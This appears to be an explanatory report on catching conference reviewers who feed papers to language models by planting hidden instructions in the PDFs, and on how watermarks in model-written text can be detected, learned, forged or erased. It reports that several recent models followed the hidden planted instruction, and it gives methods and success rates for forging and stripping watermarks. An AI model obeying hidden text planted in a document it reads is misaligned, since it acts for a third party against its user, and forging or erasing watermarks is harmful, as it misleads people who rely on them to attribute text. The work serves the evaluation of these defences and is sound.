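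Organisers could prevent that confusion by announcing that they add hidden text to papers. Some reviewers would then look for it, but ICML caught 506 people even though the method was public for nearly the whole review period. A conference can therefore probably disclose the method as long as it keeps the phrases secret.

The phrases are strong evidence about one person's review, but they don't settle whether the penalties are fair. Rejecting that person's paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the violation, though ICML had warned in its policy that a violation could lead to rejection. The penalty also depended on whether the reviewer had a paper that could be rejected, so people who broke the same rule could face very different consequences.

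It is also unclear how much the ban improves decisions. Kim and colleagues compared 1,686 papers that ICML had randomly moved to the ban with 15,191 that stayed under the looser policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Many reviewers in both groups used models, and probably few submitted a wholly machine-written review, so the comparison doesn't show that pasted reviews are harmless. But the case for the ban currently rests more on confidentiality, authors' wishes and the value of human judgment than on any measured effect on which papers are accepted.

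Several survey respondents thought the hidden instruction was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. The August 2026 homework tests only partly support this view, because Claude Opus 5 exposed the hidden instruction but three other recent models followed it.

Some respondents proposed that conferences give reviewers an approved model and log how they use it. NeurIPS is trying something similar in its *AI reviewing experiment*. For each paper, the conference randomly assigns a consenting reviewer to work without help, to freely use a model built into the review website, or to use that model with more structured guidance. With such a tool, organisers could see how reviewers use the approved model, but it can't stop anyone from uploading the paper to a different one.

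## Whether outsiders can notice, learn or forge the mark

A high detector score is evidence only while the key stays secret. Someone who knows the key can produce the pattern on purpose, and the calculated false-positive rate then no longer applies. Han and Hashimoto likewise make key secrecy a condition of the false-positive guarantee that distinguishes watermarks from other ways of tracing text.

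Even rare copying can cause more false positives than chance does. If a test has a calculated false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but one honest text in 1,000 contains a copied pattern, the test would wrongly flag about 11 honest texts in 10,000 instead of 1.

A prompted mark is especially vulnerable because the text the model reads contains the whole key. A reviewer who finds the white text in a PDF can read the complete set of letters without any analysis. Liu and colleagues tell the model never to reveal the key in its reply, but this doesn't stop a person from reading it in the document. Anyone who has the key can give the same instruction to any other model.

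### What each key exposes

An outsider who has only the marked texts learns most from the parts of a key that appear most often.

An initial-letter key covers just 26 letters, and every word begins with one of them. A letter that normally begins 5% of words begins about 15 words in a 300-word text, so counting initial letters in a few texts would reveal a strong shift. Liu and colleagues concede that anyone who knows the scheme could easily infer the green letters and imitate the mark.

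A word list is harder to see. In the earlier example, a marked 300-word answer contained 25 of the 2,171 listed words, so the average listed word would appear in about one marked answer in 87, compared with one unmarked answer in 240. An outsider would need hundreds of texts to be confident that any single word is on the list, but a fixed list becomes less safe as more marked texts circulate. A forger doesn't need the whole list, since 17 listed words were enough to pass the threshold in that example.

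A reader can spot a reused acrostic by eye, but a random string used once looks much like any other set of sentence initials. Its letter frequencies may still hint at the watermark. For example, none of the 20 sentences in the answer about scientific Greek began with T. If one in five ordinary sentences begins with T, only about 1% of ordinary texts of that length would have no sentence starting with it.

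### Whether a model can tell that a text is marked

In 2025 Liu and colleagues gave a language model marked texts and told it that each might carry a watermark. The model had to answer yes or no to whether the text was marked, then paraphrase it to remove any mark. It answered yes for 78% of the initial-letter texts, 55% of the acrostics, 51% of the texts with invisible spaces and 36% of the word-list texts.

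Liu and colleagues give no rate for unmarked text, so these figures don't show that the model recognised the marks. If it also answered yes for 55% of ordinary texts, its answers wouldn't help distinguish them from acrostics. If it did so for only 5%, a yes would be right 11 times out of 12 in an even mix of the two. The prompt may also have raised all the rates by suggesting a watermark.

The model answered yes more than twice as often for initial letters as for word lists, so something in the texts must have affected its answers. The most likely cause is the strained wording, which could lead the model to answer yes without detecting the letter rule. The model flagged only about half of the texts with invisible spaces, which also suggests that it was a poor detector, since a simple program could find a special character after every word.

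Liu and colleagues conclude that an adversary may suspect a watermark but would struggle to identify the scheme. The test supports this only indirectly, because the model was never asked which scheme it suspected. After the model tried to remove the mark, the AUC was 0.893 for initial letters and 0.908 for acrostics, about the same as after an ordinary paraphrase. For word lists it was 0.800, compared with 0.924 after an ordinary paraphrase, even though the model had flagged those texts least often.

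### Why a list that survives rewording is easier to copy

A word list that depends on the last few tokens is harder to learn than a fixed one, because each list appears only when the same tokens recur, which is rare. But rewording erases more of the mark than it would with a fixed list.

In November 2026, Carmona and colleagues measured both weaknesses. They argue that an attacker who has read a published design will choose the attack that suits that design, so people should judge a watermark by the worse of its two weaknesses. Their forgers had access to watermarked texts, ordinary texts and a model of their own, but not to the detector.

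The table gives the results for three schemes. "Forged" is the share of the best forger's texts that the real detector accepted, at a threshold that flags 5% of unmarked texts. "Erased" is the share that the most damaging edit removed from the detector's advantage over guessing. For example, a fall in AUC from 1 to 0.75 counts as 50%.

| Watermark | Pattern depends on | Forged, OPT-1.3B | Erased, OPT-1.3B | Forged, Mistral-7B | Erased, Mistral-7B |
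|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Nothing (fixed list) | 100% | 15% | 100% | 18% |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text | Previous few tokens | 6% | 66% | 9% | 68% |

The fixed list gave no protection against forgery, but forgers did little better than chance against SynthID-Text. Both models are small and old, and all the texts were in English. Carmona and colleagues also used the public release of SynthID-Text, because Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the versions they run.

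Changing the green list according to the last few tokens seems to slow a forger down but does not necessarily stop one, so Carmona and colleagues go too far in saying that schemes keyed to those tokens cannot be forged. They report a forgery rate of 5% for a list that depends on the previous four tokens, but they tried only their simplest forger on it, with 200 marked texts. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* used a stronger forger on a list that depends on a window of three tokens. The forger's success rate rose from at most 9% with 100 marked texts to 79% with 10,000, though the watermark in that test was easier to learn because it was stronger, with a delta of 4 instead of 2.

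### KeyedLex: one list per sentence

KeyedLex, Carmona and colleagues' own scheme, uses four secret green lists, each holding half the vocabulary, and works in three steps:

1. When the model finishes a sentence, a program labels each word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, and calculates the share of words in each of 13 classes.
2. The program compares these shares with four groups of sentences, formed in advance from ordinary text, and picks the closest group.
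3. Each group has its own list. While the model writes the next sentence, the software adds a delta of 2 to the score of every token on the chosen list.

For example, "A bird sang in the tree" and "The children slept in a tent" each contain two determiners, two nouns, a verb and a preposition, so the same list applies after both. Replacing words with synonyms usually leaves this mix of parts of speech unchanged. The groups can be public, because they reveal when the list changes but not which tokens are on it.

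The detector tests every sentence against all four lists. If n is the number of tokens in the sentence and gⱼ the number on list j, the score for that list is

λⱼ = gⱼ ln(p₁ / γ) + (n − gⱼ) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − γ)),

where p₁ is the share of green tokens expected in a marked sentence. The detector then combines the four scores into

S = ln(Σⱼ wⱼ e^λⱼ),

where the weight wⱼ is largest for the list that the previous sentence's grammar points to. It discards the 40% of sentences with the lowest S and adds up the rest.

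If a 20-token sentence with a p₁ of 0.75 has 15 tokens on one list and ten on each of the other three, the first list scores 2.6 and the others score −2.9. Even with equal weights, S is 1.2, compared with −2.9 for a sentence that has ten tokens on every list. The detector can therefore recognise the sentence when an edit to the previous one has spoiled the hint.

Trying every list contributes more to this robustness than grammar does. Carmona and colleagues replaced the grammar with a hash of the sentence's words and had the detector ignore the hint. This version kept 58% of its signal after a standard paraphrase, compared with 62% for the full design. Grammar helped more when the watermark was weak, raising detection from 26% to 43%.

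Because the mark depends on sentences, removing the punctuation erased about half the signal. A version that reads the text in blocks of 20 tokens kept 96% of the signal, but the forgery rate rose from 30% to 54%.

Carmona and colleagues judge each scheme by the worse of two figures, the share of forgeries accepted and the share of signal lost, and rank KeyedLex first. But these figures measure different things. A school or conference that may punish someone should worry more about a forged mark than a missed one, and SynthID-Text did much better than KeyedLex against forgery. KeyedLex also caught only 87.5% of unedited texts by OPT-1.3B at 1% false positives, compared with 98% for Unigram and 100% for SynthID-Text.

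The reported forgery rate may also understate how easily the mark can be forged. When Carmona and colleagues gave a forger the true lists, its text still passed only 56% of the time on OPT-1.3B. Someone with those lists should be able to mark text about as well as the provider, so some of the apparent resistance is probably due to a weak forger.

### Using more than one key

A provider can make the mark harder to forge by using several keys. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* proposes picking one of r keys at random for each answer and accepting a text as genuine only if exactly one key gives a high score. A forger who learns from a mixture of answers tends to copy several keys' patterns at once, so the forged text scores high on more than one key.

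If each key gives a high score independently with probability p, the chance that exactly one does is

r p (1 − p)ʳ⁻¹ ≤ (1 − 1/r)ʳ⁻¹,

which is at most 42% for four keys. In the experiments, four keys cut the success of one kind of forger from between 64% and 87% to between 15% and 26%, while the detector missed only 3% of genuine texts.

A forger who can sort the answers by key can exceed the 42% limit. Forgers who sorted them without being told the keys succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram, compared with 45% against the list that depends on three tokens. The method therefore protects a fixed list, such as Unigram's, the least, even though a fixed list most needs the protection.

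Each extra key also requires a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, the required z rises from 2.33 with one key to about 2.8 with four and 4.3 with 1,000. Replacing the key from time to time raises the threshold in the same way, because the detector must still test old texts against the retired keys.

A fresh key for each document works better when the tester knows which key belongs to which document. Someone who learns the key for one conference paper then can't use it against the reviewers of another. Current models can work with changing keys, since Liu and colleagues gave every answer its own key in their 2026 benchmark. But anyone who finds the hidden text in a paper can still copy that paper's key.

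Using a long acrostic string in pieces has a similar limit. If the detector doesn't know which piece applies and must try them all, a forger can forge the mark by copying the sentence initials of a single genuine answer.

None of these remedies prevents someone from reversing the meaning of a genuine marked text with a small change, such as adding "not". A mark that survives light editing will survive this change too, so the detector will wrongly attribute the reversed statement to the model.

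Cryptographers have tried to prevent forgery with digital signatures, which let others verify a message but not sign a new one. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) points out that in earlier schemes of this kind, any change to the signed block breaks the signature. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a signature that tolerates some substitutions, though its guarantee does not cover inserted or deleted words. The paper's detector also identifies the original text that a flagged passage came from, so an accused person could see what the model wrote. A prompt alone could not produce such a signature.

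### What a false attribution means for the person accused

Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging than erasure because it turns the watermark into false evidence. A company may be held responsible for harmful text its model never wrote. A student or reviewer may face a penalty over a score they cannot check, because both the key and the detector are private. A public detector would let accused people test their own drafts, but forgers could also use it to check their attempts.

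The mark also can't show who used the model. Anthropic says Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat. If a co-author or translator used Claude on part of a document, the result would look the same as if the accused person had used it. Before treating a match as proof, an accuser would need to show that the key was still secret when the person wrote the text and that nobody else supplied the marked passage.

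Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI survey in which 69% of ChatGPT users thought that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations. The survey measures opinion, not how often false accusations happen.

Han and Hashimoto propose a watermark designed to avoid individual accusations. The key labels each complete answer green or red. The software returns every green answer it generates, but returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise generates another. When ε is 1, it returns 37% of red answers. If half of all possible answers are green, about 73% of marked answers will be green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones. One green answer is therefore very weak evidence against its author.

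The excess of green words across many texts can still be used to estimate how much of the text is marked. If 60% of the words in a large collection were green, the estimated marked share would be (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50), or about 43%. In Han and Hashimoto's tests on web text at this setting, the typical error was about four percentage points. A conference could use such a mark to estimate how widely its reviewers use a model, but only if the model's provider had added the mark.
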